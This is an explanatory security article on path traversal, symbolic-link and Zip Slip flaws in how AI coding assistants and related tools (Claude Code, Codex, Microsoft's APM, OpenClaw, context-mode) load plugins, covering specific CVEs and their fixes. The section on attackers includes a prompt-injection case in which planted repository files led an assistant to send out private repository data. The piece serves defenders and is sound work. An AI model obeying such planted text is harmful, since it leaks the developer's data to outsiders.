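# Path traversal and plugin loading in AI coding assistants

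## How coding assistants load plugins and resolve file paths

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding assistants, programs in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. Both accept plugins, which are installable folders of components that extend the assistant. A plugin may contain skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the model reads when a task requires them. It may contain hooks, which are commands the assistant runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. It may also include an MCP server, a separate program that provides tools to the assistant through the Model Context Protocol. A manifest, usually the file `plugin.json`, names the plugin and may give the locations of its components.

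All of these components are files that the assistant has to find before it can use them. It takes a name or path, often written by someone else, and has the operating system open whatever is there. Path traversal means making a program use a file outside the intended folder by controlling all or part of that path. The problem predates language models and has affected web servers, FTP servers and container software. It has particular consequences in coding assistants because they run some of the files they load and pass others to a model as instructions.

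### From marketplace entry to loaded plugin

Suppose a developer, Ana, installs version 2.1.0 of a fictitious plugin, `formatter`, in Claude Code on a Linux machine. She starts from a marketplace called `acme-tools`. A marketplace is a catalogue file, `marketplace.json`, that lists plugins and where to fetch them. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, each plugin's entry needs at least a name and a source. The source can be a folder in the marketplace's own repository, a git repository or a subfolder of one, a package from npm (the JavaScript package registry), a zip archive on a web server, or a local command that produces the plugin folder.

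A marketplace owner can write a plugin's source as a path, such as `./plugins/formatter`. Claude Code resolves this path against the marketplace root, although the catalogue file is one level down, in `.claude-plugin/`. The owner can also set a base folder and write only `formatter`, and the two strings are then combined into one path. A git source that points to a subfolder also includes a path. In Codex the field is `source.path`, which is also resolved against the marketplace root, according to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*.

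The assistant then fetches the plugin. For a git source, Claude Code clones the repository, and the entry can pin an exact commit. For an npm source, it runs `npm install`. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, this command runs with lifecycle scripts enabled, so a package's install scripts can execute before Claude Code has read any component. Codex downloads npm packages without running those scripts.

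When a plugin comes as a zip archive, Claude Code looks for the `.claude-plugin/` folder at the top of the archive and then inside a single top-level folder. It refuses archives larger than 256 MiB. The catalogue entry can include a SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint of the exact file, and Claude Code refuses to install a download that does not match it. Whoever built the archive chose the name of every file in it, and the unpacking program uses those names to decide where to write the files. Developers can also skip the marketplace by using the `--plugin-url` option, which Anthropic added in May 2026. It fetches a plugin archive for the current session only.

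Claude Code then copies the plugin into a cache, with nested folders for the marketplace, plugin and version, so Ana's copy goes to `/home/ana/.claude/plugins/cache/acme-tools/formatter/2.1.0`. OpenAI uses nearly the same layout under `~/.codex/plugins/cache/`, and LangChain documents a similar versioned cache for its tool dcode. The marketplace name, plugin name and version all come from outside and are used as folder names. A slash or ".." in one of them could move the copy somewhere else, so Anthropic bars path separators from plugin names. The copying program also has to handle symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another path. If it follows every link, it copies the target's contents into the plugin, wherever the target is on the machine.

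Claude Code does not copy every plugin. When Ana adds a marketplace from a folder on her own disk, Claude Code loads a plugin with a relative source directly from that folder, and Anthropic notes that edits there take effect at the next session start or reload. If a copied plugin's root folder has a `package.json` and a supported lockfile, Claude Code also installs the JavaScript packages the plugin depends on, without running their install scripts. A failed install does not stop the plugin from loading.

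The loader next reads the manifest, which is optional in Claude Code. Without one, Claude Code scans default folders such as `skills/` and `hooks/`. A manifest can point to other locations through keys such as `skills`, `commands`, `agents`, `hooks` and `mcpServers`. Each accepts a path relative to the plugin root, and most accept a list. The plugin's author writes these paths, but the marketplace owner may write some too, because a marketplace entry can hold the same fields. OpenAI's portable format always keeps skills in `skills/` and server configuration in `mcp.json`, and only OpenAI's own settings, such as hooks and icons, still take paths. A loader with fixed locations has fewer externally supplied paths to check, although a symbolic link at a fixed location can still lead out of the plugin folder.

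Finally, the assistant loads what it found. Claude Code does this when a session starts or when the user reloads plugins. According to Anthropic, it includes the name and description of each skill the model can invoke on its own in the model's context on every turn, and adds a skill's full text only when the model uses it. It registers hooks for more than thirty events, including the start of a session and the moments before and after a tool call. It starts a plugin's MCP servers automatically once the plugin is enabled. Hook commands and server configurations usually locate their scripts with the variable `${CLAUDE_PLUGIN_ROOT}`, which Claude Code replaces with the plugin's absolute path. The rest of the path is whatever the plugin's author wrote after the variable. Codex supplies the same variable for compatibility, but it skips a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted them.

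### How an operating system resolves a path

The operating system follows a path one component at a time. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *PATH_RESOLUTION(7)*, it first chooses a starting folder. If the path begins with "/", it is absolute, and the search starts at the root directory of the process that made the request. Any other path is relative, and the search starts at that process's working directory, the folder in which it is currently running. A single dot means the current folder and two dots mean its parent. In the root directory, which has no parent, two dots mean the root directory itself.

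The working directory determines which file a relative path names, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the path. For example, a Claude Code plugin may declare a monitor, which is a background command that reports to the model. Claude Code runs that command in the session's working directory, normally the developer's project. A catalogue entry may name a command that produces login headers for a download, and Claude Code runs that one from the configuration folder, `~/.claude`. The path `./check.sh` would therefore name a file in the project in the first case and a file in the developer's private configuration in the second. Neither command runs from the plugin's folder. For a command with no slash, such as `node`, the system instead searches a list of program folders.

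When the system reaches a symbolic link in the middle of a path, it continues from the link's target. If the link is the last component, whether the system follows it depends on the system call. For example, according to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, `lstat` returns information about the link itself, while `stat` returns information about the file it points to. A program that checks such a path with `lstat` and then opens it normally has therefore checked the link but opened the target file.

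The table below shows how paths resolve in Ana's copy of `formatter`. The plugin root is `/home/ana/.claude/plugins/cache/acme-tools/formatter/2.1.0`, and it contains a link, `docs`, that points to `/home/ana/notes`. A program has placed the root in front of each relative path before opening it. The table leaves out the checks that an assistant may add. Both vendors require component paths to stay inside the plugin root.

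| Path as written | File that the system opens | Inside the plugin root? |
|---|---|---|
| `./commands/deploy.md` | `commands/deploy.md` in the plugin root | Yes |
| `../1.9.0/commands/deploy.md` | the same file in an older version of the plugin | No |
| `../../../../../settings.json` | `/home/ana/.claude/settings.json` | No |
| `/etc/hosts` | `/etc/hosts` | No |
| `./docs/guide.md` | `/home/ana/notes/guide.md` | No |
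| `./docs/../guide.md` | `/home/ana/guide.md` | No |

The path in the second row goes up one level to reach another version, which may well exist because Claude Code keeps a superseded copy on disk for roughly 14 days. The path in the third row goes up from the version folder through `formatter`, `acme-tools`, `cache` and `plugins` to `.claude`, where Claude Code keeps the user's settings.

The result in the `/etc/hosts` row depends on how the program joins the two parts. Python's `os.path.join` and Node.js's `path.resolve` discard the root when the second part is absolute. Node's `path.join` keeps the root and produces a harmless path inside the plugin. Two programs with similar-looking code can therefore treat the same manifest differently.

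The last two rows contain a path that looks harmless as text. A reader would expect `./docs/../guide.md` to mean `guide.md` in the plugin root, because the two dots appear to undo `docs`. But the operating system first follows the `docs` link to `/home/ana/notes`, then moves to that folder's parent and looks for `guide.md` there. The file a path names therefore depends on both its text and the links on disk when the system opens it.

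### Path traversal and link following as weakness classes

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software flaws that security advisories use to classify vulnerabilities. Its entry *CWE-22* covers path traversal. A product has this flaw when it uses external input to build a path that should stay inside a restricted folder, but doesn't neutralise special elements in the input that can make the path resolve outside that folder. MITRE calls this relative path traversal when the special element is a "../" sequence, as in the second and third rows of the table. The `/etc/hosts` row is an absolute path traversal.

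In MITRE's example of path traversal, a social network stores each user's profile as a file in `/users/cwe/profiles` and appends the requested user name to that path without checking it. A visitor who enters `../../../etc/passwd` as the user name receives the system's password file. A coding assistant reading a plugin manifest similarly appends a manifest field to the path of the plugin's root folder. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and lists AI and machine learning as the technology for this weakness, with the label "Often Prevalent". This is a qualitative rating, not a measure of how many such products have the flaw.

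MITRE has a separate entry for link following, *CWE-59*, in which a product accesses a file by name but does not properly prevent that name from identifying a link or shortcut to an unintended resource. The path `./docs/guide.md` is such a case. It would pass a filter for ".." because it contains no suspicious characters and the redirection is on the disk. MITRE places path traversal and link following under a broader class, the use of an incorrectly resolved name or reference. "Zip Slip", an attack for which MITRE cites a 2018 publication by the security company Snyk, can use either weakness. The attacker builds an archive whose file names cause the unpacking program to write outside the extraction folder, through parent steps or links.

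In many of MITRE's older examples of link following, a user with an account on a shared machine plants a link where a more privileged program will later write. Plugins and repositories make this easier for the attacker because git and common archive formats can store symbolic links. The link arrives with the download, so the attacker doesn't need an account on Ana's machine.

### Reading, writing and loading an outside file

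Once a path leads outside the intended folder, the damage depends on what the program does with the file. The program may read the file and disclose its contents, which in a coding assistant can enter the model's context and then appear in an answer, a commit or a call to an outside tool. It may also create, overwrite or delete the file. MITRE notes that an attacker could bypass authentication by adding a new account at the end of a password file.

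In the remaining case, the assistant loads the file as one of its own components. Hook definitions supply commands for it to run, a server configuration specifies a process for it to start, and a Markdown file becomes a skill. In MITRE's list of consequences, an attacker runs code by first creating or overwriting a program or library that something else later executes. A plugin loader can make that step unnecessary because it opens a component and puts it to use in the same operation.

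To exploit loading, an attacker needs a suitable file to already exist at the path. Ana's `/etc/hosts` is useless as a hook definition. A suitable file is more likely to be in the repository she has open, since strangers may have written most of it, or in another plugin's folder. An attacker who can also write outside the intended folder can create the file first.

Even with that condition, loading deserves the most attention in these tools, mainly because of permissions. For ordinary software, MITRE recommends running code with the lowest privileges the task needs, if possible under an isolated account, so that a successful attack gives no immediate access to everything else. A coding assistant usually runs under the developer's own account, with the developer's source code and credentials in reach. Anthropic says of plugins, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". Kapner (2026), in *Securing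 Claude Code plug-ins*, describes the result as full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, and notes that the marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandbox. OpenAI is somewhat stricter. It reviews submissions to its public directory and does not accept plugins with hooks there.

The other reason is that the file doesn't have to be a program. A skill is plain text, and the model acts on it with whatever tools the session already has. A skill from outside the plugin folder can also affect the model before anyone invokes it, because its name and description are in the context on every turn. Someone who searches a plugin only for executable code would miss such a skill.

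### Who supplies the path

Three kinds of attacker can supply text that becomes a file path. The plugin's author has the widest reach, because they write the manifest, the file names in the archive and the links in the folder, and often run the marketplace too. If Ana has knowingly enabled a plugin with hooks, its author gains little from path traversal, since the plugin can already run code through its hooks and servers. The author gains more when the assistant restricts what the plugin can do. For example, Codex does not run a plugin's hooks until the user trusts them, so a path that made Codex treat other files as already trusted would cross a security boundary. OpenAI also notes that Codex can install or refresh a configured plugin's files even while the plugin is disabled, so a write that escapes the intended folder during unpacking can take effect before the plugin is active.

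Path traversal also gets around review. Reading the plugin folder or checking the archive's digest covers only the files inside the plugin, not a file elsewhere on the disk that one of its paths refers to. Removing the plugin later deletes its folder but leaves behind anything the plugin wrote outside it.

A repository's author is in a weaker position, because the developer has only opened a folder and has not chosen to install anything. Still, a repository can contain settings that enable plugins, MCP server definitions, and complete plugins in its `.claude/skills/` folder. For Codex, it can contain a marketplace file and a project configuration. The main barrier is a prompt asking the developer whether to trust the folder. Codex reads a project's configuration only after the developer has trusted the project, and Claude Code requires trust verification the first time it runs in a codebase.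 Claude Code skips that verification in non-interactive runs with the `-p` option, which developers use in scripts, but running with `-p` is not enough to load a plugin from the repository's skills folder.

Anthropic has also narrowed what a repository can supply. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code read plugin configuration values from a project's settings files, so a cloned repository could insert values into the hook commands and server configurations of plugins that the developer had installed for other reasons. The repository could thus make a plugin's command harmful even if the plugin's author had done nothing wrong. Claude Code now ignores plugin configuration values in those files.

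The third attacker only plants text that the model will read, without writing a plugin or a repository setting. In this technique, called prompt injection, the model follows text in a file, page or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, traces the problem to how the model selects tools. The assistant, acting as host, gives the model the name, free-text description and input format of every available tool, and the model uses that text to decide which tool to call. The protocol does not separate instructions from data, so a document that the model fetches for information can also influence its next tool call.

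Shen and colleagues describe an early 2025 incident in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one of the files through a repository tool, then used a second tool to send out data from private repositories. The assistant had legitimate access to everything it used. Attackers can use the same method with file paths by planting text that instructs the model to call a file tool with a path they choose. The tool server then receives a well-formed request from a legitimate client.

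This route is less certain to work than a path in a manifest, because the model may ignore the planted text and the assistant may ask the developer to approve the call. Shen and colleagues consider the attack structurally new, with no direct equivalent in classical software security. That seems right for the way the path reaches the server. But if the server then joins the path to its permitted folder and opens a file outside that folder, it has an ordinary CWE-22 flaw, and the fix is the same as if a person had typed the path.

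## Paths and names declared in a plugin's manifest

The manifest is the simplest place to put a hostile path, because the attack doesn't need a special archive or a symbolic link and doesn't depend on what a model does. The plugin's author writes a string, the installer joins it to a root folder, and the program opens or creates the file or folder at the resulting path. Unless the joined path is checked before it is used, the author can choose any location that the developer's account can access.

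Three flaws that became public between February and May 2026 come from trusting a joined or recorded path in this way. The trusted string was a component's path in Microsoft's APM, the plugin's own name in OpenClaw, and, in the context-mode plugin, a path that another program had stored earlier.

### Component paths in Microsoft's APM

APM, the Agent Package Manager, manages skills, prompts and plugins roughly as npm manages JavaScript libraries. A developer lists what a project needs in `apm.yml` and runs `apm install`. APM converts a marketplace plugin to its own layout by copying the components named in `plugin.json` into `.apm/`.

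The flaw in that copying step has the public identifier CVE-2026-44641. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2379* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source packages, APM joined the paths in the manifest fields `agents`, `skills`, `commands` and `hooks` to the path of the plugin's folder and copied what it found there. For most of these paths, it checked only that something existed there and that it wasn't a symbolic link. It never checked whether the location was inside the plugin's folder. Anthropic requires relative paths in these fields, but that rule protects people only when the program reading the manifest enforces it.

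Suppose the manifest of Ana's `formatter` plugin gives `/home/ana/notes/clients.md` as its `commands` path, and she installs it with APM 0.8.11. Because the path is absolute, Python's join returns it unchanged. The file exists and is not a link, so it passes both tests, and APM copies it to `.apm/prompts/clients.prompt.md`. Later in the same `apm install`, APM copies the prompt files from that folder, including Ana's client notes, into her project's `.github/prompts/` folder, where GitHub Copilot looks for reusable prompts. A relative path with enough ".." steps has the same effect, and if the path leads to a folder, APM copies everything beneath it.

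The published proof of concept did this on Windows with a one-line test file. The command finished normally and reported integrating one prompt, with nothing to alert the developer. That test covered the whole process for a plugin in a local folder. For plugins from GitHub, the tester replaced the cloning step with a stand-in and ran the rest of APM's download code, which copied the outside file into `.apm/prompts/`. This is good evidence that remote installs are affected too, because local and remote installs use the same conversion code. Indirect dependencies are also exposed, so Ana could lose her notes to a plugin she has never heard of if a package she chose depends on it.

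APM already had a better check in the same source file. The function that reads a plugin's MCP server configuration resolves the path, rejects it if it leaves the plugin root, and rejects symbolic links. Whoever wrote that function evidently knew about the problem, but the other fields didn't get this check, perhaps because copying a Markdown file looks less dangerous than starting a server.

During the install, the attack only copies Ana's file into her own project, and APM does not send it to anyone. For the attacker to get the file, Ana would have to commit it and push it to a repository the attacker can read, or another program would have to send it out. That program could be a folder-syncing service, or an assistant that loads the prompt into a model's context and later passes text to an outside tool, as in the GitHub incident that Shen and colleagues describe.

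A commit is fairly likely, since teams keep prompt folders in version control to share them, but a push to a private repository exposes nothing to an outsider. The attacker also has to write the path without seeing the machine's file system. An absolute path into a home folder requires the user name, and a relative path depends on how deeply the project folder is nested, so the realistic targets are files in standard locations.

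GitLab's *CVE-2026-44641* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, with high ratings for confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality rating looks harsh because the file is still on its owner's disk. As for integrity, plugins are already allowed to add prompts to `.github/prompts/`, so the flaw only adds the ability to fill those files with content from the developer's machine.

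That ability matters because the plugin doesn't need to contain any code. A malicious hook could read Ana's notes directly, but only once her assistant ran it. The manifest path takes effect during installation, when most developers expect a package manager only to fetch files.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 0.8.12, and all earlier versions are vulnerable. The remedy OSV lists is to resolve each component path and reject it if it points outside the plugin root. This applies to all four fields, including both ways a manifest can declare hooks. OSV also lists regression tests, including one that checks that APM still accepts ordinary files inside the plugin. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46383* (2026) covers a separate flaw in APM's archive handling on Windows.

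### A package name as a folder name in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's machine and takes requests through chat services such as Telegram and Discord. It is used for more than coding, but like a coding assistant, it runs commands and loads plugins. A long-running process called the gateway loads the plugins, many of which are npm packages.

An npm package name can begin with a scope, which identifies the publisher, as in `@acme/formatter`. OpenClaw gives each plugin a subfolder of `~/.openclaw/extensions/`, named after the package without its scope. In versions affected by CVE-2026-28447, removing the scope could leave `..` as the folder name. The hostile package name below comes from OSV's *OpenClaw has a Path Traversal in Plugin Installation* (2026).

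| Name in `package.json` | Name without the scope | Folder that receives the plugin's files |
|---|---|---|
| `@acme/formatter` | `formatter` | `~/.openclaw/extensions/formatter` |
| `@malicious/..` | `..` | `~/.openclaw/` |

A filter that searched the original name for "../" would have found nothing, because the slash comes before the dots. The dangerous value appears only after OpenClaw changes the string, so a check has to come after the last change. In a copy of the older code on Hugging Face, the installer passes the name through `safeDirName` and joins the result to the extensions folder without checking where the joined path leads. On Windows, the installer also let through backslashes, which Windows treats as folder separators, so a crafted name could climb more than one level.

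The files landed in OpenClaw's state folder, where they could overwrite the program's own data. OSV's entry describes no further effect. But OpenClaw installs hook packages under `~/.openclaw/hooks/`, one level below that folder, so an attacker might be able to supply something that the program later runs. The severity ratings are nearly the reverse of APM's, with no effect on confidentiality and a high effect on integrity and availability. Here the attacker already knows the files' contents and controls where they go.

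An attacker still needs someone to install the plugin. According to OSV, only an operator can do so in many deployments, sometimes on a different machine from the one that runs the gateway. Once loaded, a hostile plugin can do more harm than putting a folder in the wrong place, because OpenClaw runs plugins inside its own process and treats them as trusted code, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026). The traversal also lets the plugin do damage during installation, before OpenClaw has loaded it.

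OSV lists the flaw as affecting versions from 2026.1.20 onwards, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-28447* starts at 2026.1.29-beta.1. Both give 2026.2.1 as the fixed version. A March 2026 assessment in MITRE's record lists no known exploitation.

To fix this, OpenClaw now validates the plugin's identifier and confirms that the resolved install folder is still inside the extensions folder. Validation rejects the patterns the developers anticipated, and the location check catches names that get past it, as Windows backslashes did in the older code. In a later copy of the code on Hugging Face, the installer refuses a bad name with the message "invalid plugin name: path traversal detected". The release notes for version 2026.2.1 list the same protection for hook install paths (OpenClaw, 2026).

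### OpenClaw's checks on extension entries and hook modules

That fix controls where a plugin's files go, but a plugin's `package.json` also lists files for OpenClaw to load. Entries under `openclaw.extensions` list the plugin's code files, and those under `openclaw.hooks` list folders that each contain a description and a handler script. OpenClaw imports these scripts into its own process, so an entry that points outside the package could make it run a file that isn't part of the plugin.

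OpenClaw's developers closed this route in a commit titled *fix(security): enforce plugin and hook path containment*, released in version 2026.2.19. The older code for finding hook packages already compared paths as text, but a symbolic link inside the package could pass that comparison even if it pointed outside. The new check also follows symbolic links before comparing paths, and it refuses any path it cannot resolve.

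OpenClaw applies the check several times. During installation, it rejects a hook package if any of its entries leads outside the package. When it searches its folders for plugins, it skips any extension entry that escapes and records an error. It checks again just before importing a plugin's main file or a hook's handler, because another program may have replaced a file with a link since installation. If a plugin fails this last check, OpenClaw gives it an error status and moves on to the next one.

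In one of the commit's tests, a package refers to a working hook outside its own folder, once as `../outside` and once through a link inside the package, and installation has to fail both times. In another test, a plugin's entry file is a link to an outside script that would raise an error if OpenClaw ran it. According to the notes for the same release (OpenClaw, 2026), plugin discovery also blocks folders that any user on the machine can write to and folders with suspicious ownership. A plugin in such a folder could pass a containment check and still include code that someone else had put there.

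OpenClaw also loads modules from other places, and its developers added the checks for those at different times. The gateway's configuration can name a transform, a JavaScript or TypeScript module that OpenClaw runs when handling an incoming web request. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28456* (2026), from version 2026.1.5 until the fix in 2026.2.14, the gateway did not sufficiently restrict that module's path before importing it. A related entry, OSV's *GHSA-7xhj-55q9-pc3m*, adds that the gateway accepted absolute paths and did not keep relative ones inside the transforms folder.

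OpenClaw then confined transforms to that folder, but compared paths only as text. According to OSV's *GHSA-659f-22xc-98f2* (2026), a link inside the folder could still make the gateway import code from elsewhere. Version 2026.2.19 had already added link-aware checks for plugins and hook packages, but only version 2026.2.22 fixed the flaw in transforms. To use either transform flaw, an attacker needed considerable access, such as the ability to change the gateway's configuration. As in APM, a sound check existed, but neighbouring code did not use it. Developers who fix one such flaw should therefore search for every place where the program uses a string to locate a file.

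The root folder can come from an untrusted source. OpenClaw has bundled hooks, some of them on by default, and an environment variable can set the folder it loads them from. In versions up to 2026.3.28, a `.env` file in the user's workspace could set that variable, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41336*. Repositories often include such a file, so a repository's author could replace the trusted hooks with a folder of their own. A containment check would have accepted every file in that folder because it had become the root. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.31.

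### A stored path in the context-mode plugin

Programs also save paths to files and reuse them on a later run. A saved path may look like the program's own data, even if someone has edited the file since. A flaw of this kind affected context-mode, a third-party plugin for Claude Code.

Claude Code records its installed plugins in `installed_plugins.json`. Each entry has an `installPath` value, the folder that holds the plugin. According to the release notes of the context-mode plugin, an automatic update can leave this value pointing to a folder that no longer exists, and all of the plugin's hooks then fail. The maintainer added a repair routine in version 1.0.96. If the folder at `installPath` was missing, the routine created a symbolic link at that path to context-mode's actual folder, so Claude Code could still find the plugin.

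The routine ran when the plugin started, at the first tool call of a session and after a new installation. The maintainer had also written a hook for the start of each session, but Claude Code never ran it in version 1.0.96 because the plugin had not registered it.

The routine created the link wherever `installPath` pointed. The security company Aikido lists this flaw as AIKIDO-2026-10611 in *context-mode is vulnerable to Path Traversal* (2026) and rates it high risk, with a score of 75. Only version 1.0.96 has the flaw. Since version 1.0.97, the routine creates a link only if the path is inside `~/.claude/plugins/cache/`.

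The same release fixed how the routine chose its registry entry. According to context-mode, the old code accepted any entry whose name contained "context-mode", so it could have taken the path of an unrelated plugin with a similar name. The routine now requires an exact match.

The high rating is difficult to justify from what Aikido and the maintainer describe. An attacker would first have to change `installed_plugins.json`, and could then probably direct Claude Code to a folder of hostile plugin code instead. Aikido calls the value "potentially attacker-influenced", and the maintainer writes of a "corrupted registry", but neither describes an actual attack. The maintainer also seems to overstate the flaw by referring to arbitrary writes. The attacker would choose where the link appeared, but it would always point to context-mode's own folder, and the operating system refuses to create a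 link where something already exists. The flaw would be most useful to an attacker who could change that one file but do little else.

The maintainer later reduced the number of stored paths. According to the notes for version 1.0.138, context-mode allows absolute paths in the plugin cache and the user's home configuration if a repair routine maintains them. Files that developers commit to a repository must use portable commands instead. The change was mainly for reliability, since stored paths went stale after upgrades or ended up on other people's machines. It also means that later runs rely on fewer saved paths.

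### How the three flaws differ

| | APM | OpenClaw's install folder | context-mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Component path in `plugin.json` | Package name in `package.json` | `installPath` in Claude Code's registry |
| Who can supply it | The plugin's author | The plugin's author | Claude Code, or anyone who can edit the registry |
| Moment of use | Installation | Installation | Mostly a later start or tool call |
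| Effect | Reads an outside file and copies it into the project | Writes the plugin's files outside their folder | Creates a link outside the plugin cache |
| Folder that the fix enforces | The plugin root | The extensions folder | The whole plugin cache |
| Fixed version | 0.8.12 | 2026.2.1 | 1.0.97 |

For a developer, the APM flaw is the most worrying of the three. It worked with a plugin that contained no code, and it exposed private files unrelated to the plugin. The OpenClaw flaw required a similar mistake from the user but mainly put OpenClaw's own data at risk. The context-mode flaw required the attacker to have access already.

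Each fix confines the path to a folder, but some of these folders hold more than one plugin. A component path that stays inside the plugin root can reach only that plugin's files. context-mode requires `installPath` to stay inside the plugin cache, which holds every plugin that Claude Code has copied, so a path into another plugin's folder would still pass. OpenClaw's check that paths stay inside its extensions folder has a similar weakness. `@acme/formatter` and `@other/formatter` both become `formatter` without their scopes, and the check accepts the resulting path for either package.

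## Archives and symbolic links inside plugin packages

A plugin whose manifest contains no suspicious paths can still reach files outside its folder, because the names of archived files and the targets of symbolic links are also paths. Microsoft fixed APM's manifest flaw, CVE-2026-44641, in version 0.8.12, but two other routes stayed open until version 0.13.0. One was in the code that unpacks archives, and the other was in the code that copies prompts out of a downloaded package.

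### How unpacking turns names into files

npm packages use tar, a common archive format on Unix systems. According to the Python documentation's *tarfile*, a tar archive is a sequence of members, each with a header followed by the file's data. The header gives the member's name, its type and, for a link, its target. These fields can hold any text, including the name of a file that never existed on the author's machine.

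A simple unpacking program goes through an archive's members in order. It joins each member's name to the destination folder, creates any missing folders and writes the data. The same join causes trouble with manifests, but here the program writes to the resulting path, and the attacker supplies the contents as well as the name.

Suppose such a program unpacks Ana's `formatter` plugin into `/home/ana/.claude/plugins/cache/acme-tools/formatter/2.1.0`, and the archive has these four members.

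| Member name | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `commands/deploy.md` | File | Written inside the plugin folder |
| `../1.9.0/commands/deploy.md` | File | Overwrites a command in the older version |
| `docs` | Link to `/home/ana/notes` | Link created inside the plugin folder |
| `docs/guide.md` | File | Written to `/home/ana/notes/guide.md` |

A search for ".." finds the second member but not the fourth. The name `docs/guide.md` is harmless until the program creates the `docs` link, so a check has to consider what earlier members have put on the disk. An archive can also contain the same name twice. The later copy normally replaces the earlier one, so someone who inspects only the first copy may approve a file that never gets installed.

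Writing files outside the destination in this way is called Zip Slip, an attack that Snyk made public on 5 June 2018. Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability* reports thousands of affected projects, including some from HP, Amazon and Apache, and notes that this type of flaw is older. The flaw was most common in Java, which had no central library for high-level archive extraction. Developers wrote their own extraction code and shared it on sites such as Stack Overflow, and Snyk blames those snippets for spreading the flaw. Despite its name, the attack also works with other formats that Snyk lists, including tar, rar and 7z.

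### An archive that APM unpacked only to identify it

APM can install a plugin from a bundle, a `.tar.gz` file on the developer's disk. It no longer installs bundles in an older format, but it still checks for them so that it can show a helpful error message. GitHub's *GHSA-MQ5J-PW29-JCV3* (2026) describes CVE-2026-46383, a flaw in this check.

To check whether a bundle was in the old format, which has `apm.lock.yaml` at the top level and no `plugin.json`, APM unpacked the whole bundle into a temporary folder. It first rejected symbolic links and hard links (second names for the same file on disk), but not paths that are absolute on Windows, such as those beginning with `D:/`. When Python joins a folder to an absolute path, such as `/etc/hosts` on Linux or a `D:/` path on Windows, it discards the folder, so APM wrote the file wherever the archive's author had chosen.

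APM reported that the format was out of date and stopped with an error only after it had written the file. A developer who saw that message would reasonably assume that the install had changed nothing. In tests on Windows 11 with Python 3.11.9, a crafted bundle created a file outside the temporary folder and, in another run, overwrote an existing one. It also replaced a project's `.github/workflows/ci.yml`, a file of commands that GitHub runs automatically for the project. The tester did not run the replaced workflow. The developer would usually have to commit and push it first, and might notice the change before doing so.

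APM did not need to write anything at this stage, because Python's tar module can list the names in an archive without extracting it, which is enough to check for `apm.lock.yaml` and `plugin.json`.

In the same source file, the function that recognises the current bundle format rejects drive letters, absolute Windows paths and parent-directory steps before it extracts a bundle, but the function for the old format did not use this safer check. A deprecated command, `apm unpack`, rejected names with a leading "/" or a "..", but it also let absolute Windows paths through and finished without an error.

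The reported flaw affects APM only on Windows with Python 3.10 or 3.11. The attacker has to persuade someone to run `apm install` on a local file, and the write succeeds only where that person's account has permission. GitLab rates the flaw 5.5 out of 10, which seems fair given these limits. It lists every version before 0.13.0 as affected, though the tester reproduced the flaw only in 0.12.4 and in the development code at the time. If the function rejected only links, as a literal reading of GitHub's description suggests, a name containing ".." might also have worked on Linux with an old Python version, but the tester reported only the Windows case.

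### A committed link that becomes a project file

Many plugins arrive through git, so APM has no archive to unpack. Git stores a symbolic link as an entry containing the target's path and recreates the link when someone clones the repository. The target doesn't have to exist on the author's machine.

CVE-2026-45539 is a flaw in how APM handled symbolic links. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2377* (2026), APM cloned a dependency into the project's `apm_modules/` folder with its links intact. It searched that folder for prompts and agent definitions (files that set up a specialised assistant) and read each one with a Python function that follows links. It then wrote the text as an ordinary file into the folders where coding assistants look for prompts and agents.

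If `formatter` contains a prompt file that is a symbolic link to `/home/ana/notes/clients.md`, Ana's client notes end up in `.github/prompts/`. The manifest flaw had the same result, but this one works even if `plugin.json` is clean or missing.

The published test used a harmless marker file in place of a secret. The tester committed two symbolic links to the file in a package, then installed the package with the normal command, using git settings that redirected the GitHub address to a local repository. APM copied the marker text into six files for five coding assistants, and the copies remained after the tester deleted the original. In the Codex file, the text became part of the developer instructions, which the model reads as guidance. Private text could therefore enter a model's context without anyone opening the file that contained it.

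APM had three safeguards that might have caught this, and each missed it for a different reason:

- APM calculated the package's content hash before following any links. The hash therefore covered the link but not the file at the other end. It stayed the same between installs even when the text that APM copied was different.
- The pre-deployment scan skipped symbolic links, so it never examined the text that APM was about to copy. Skipping links is sensible for a scanner, since following them would make it read outside files too. But it is safe only if the copying code also skips them.
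- The `apm audit` command checked the project after installation and found nothing. By then the copied text was in ordinary files.

Git then makes the leak more likely to spread. The `.gitignore` file that APM writes lists only `apm_modules/`, so git ignores the link, but `git add -A` stages the copied text for the next commit. A colleague who reviews that commit sees a new prompt file and no sign of a link.

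The most worrying case is an automated job that reinstalls plugins and commits the results without human review. Build servers often keep access tokens in environment variables, and a program on any Linux machine can read its own variables through the same path, `/proc/self/environ`. If a plugin contained a link to that path, APM would copy its own variables into the project. OSV lists this as a likely consequence, but the tester did not try it with real secrets.

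Here too, APM already had a suitable check. A shared function rejects symbolic links, files with more than one hard link and anything that resolves outside the package, but APM used it only for instruction files. According to comments in the code, links in `apm_modules/` were harmless unless some program followed them unsafely, which APM did. As with its other two flaws, APM lacked a single function that every file operation had to go through.

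GitLab's *CVE-2026-45539* (2026) rates the flaw 7.4 and lists the affected versions as 0.5.4 up to, but not including, 0.13.0. Like OSV, it lists this flaw under the package name `apm`, but it lists the archive flaw under `apm-cli`. Scanners usually match packages by name, so one that sees only `apm-cli` in a project could report the archive flaw and miss this more serious one.

### Python's extraction filters

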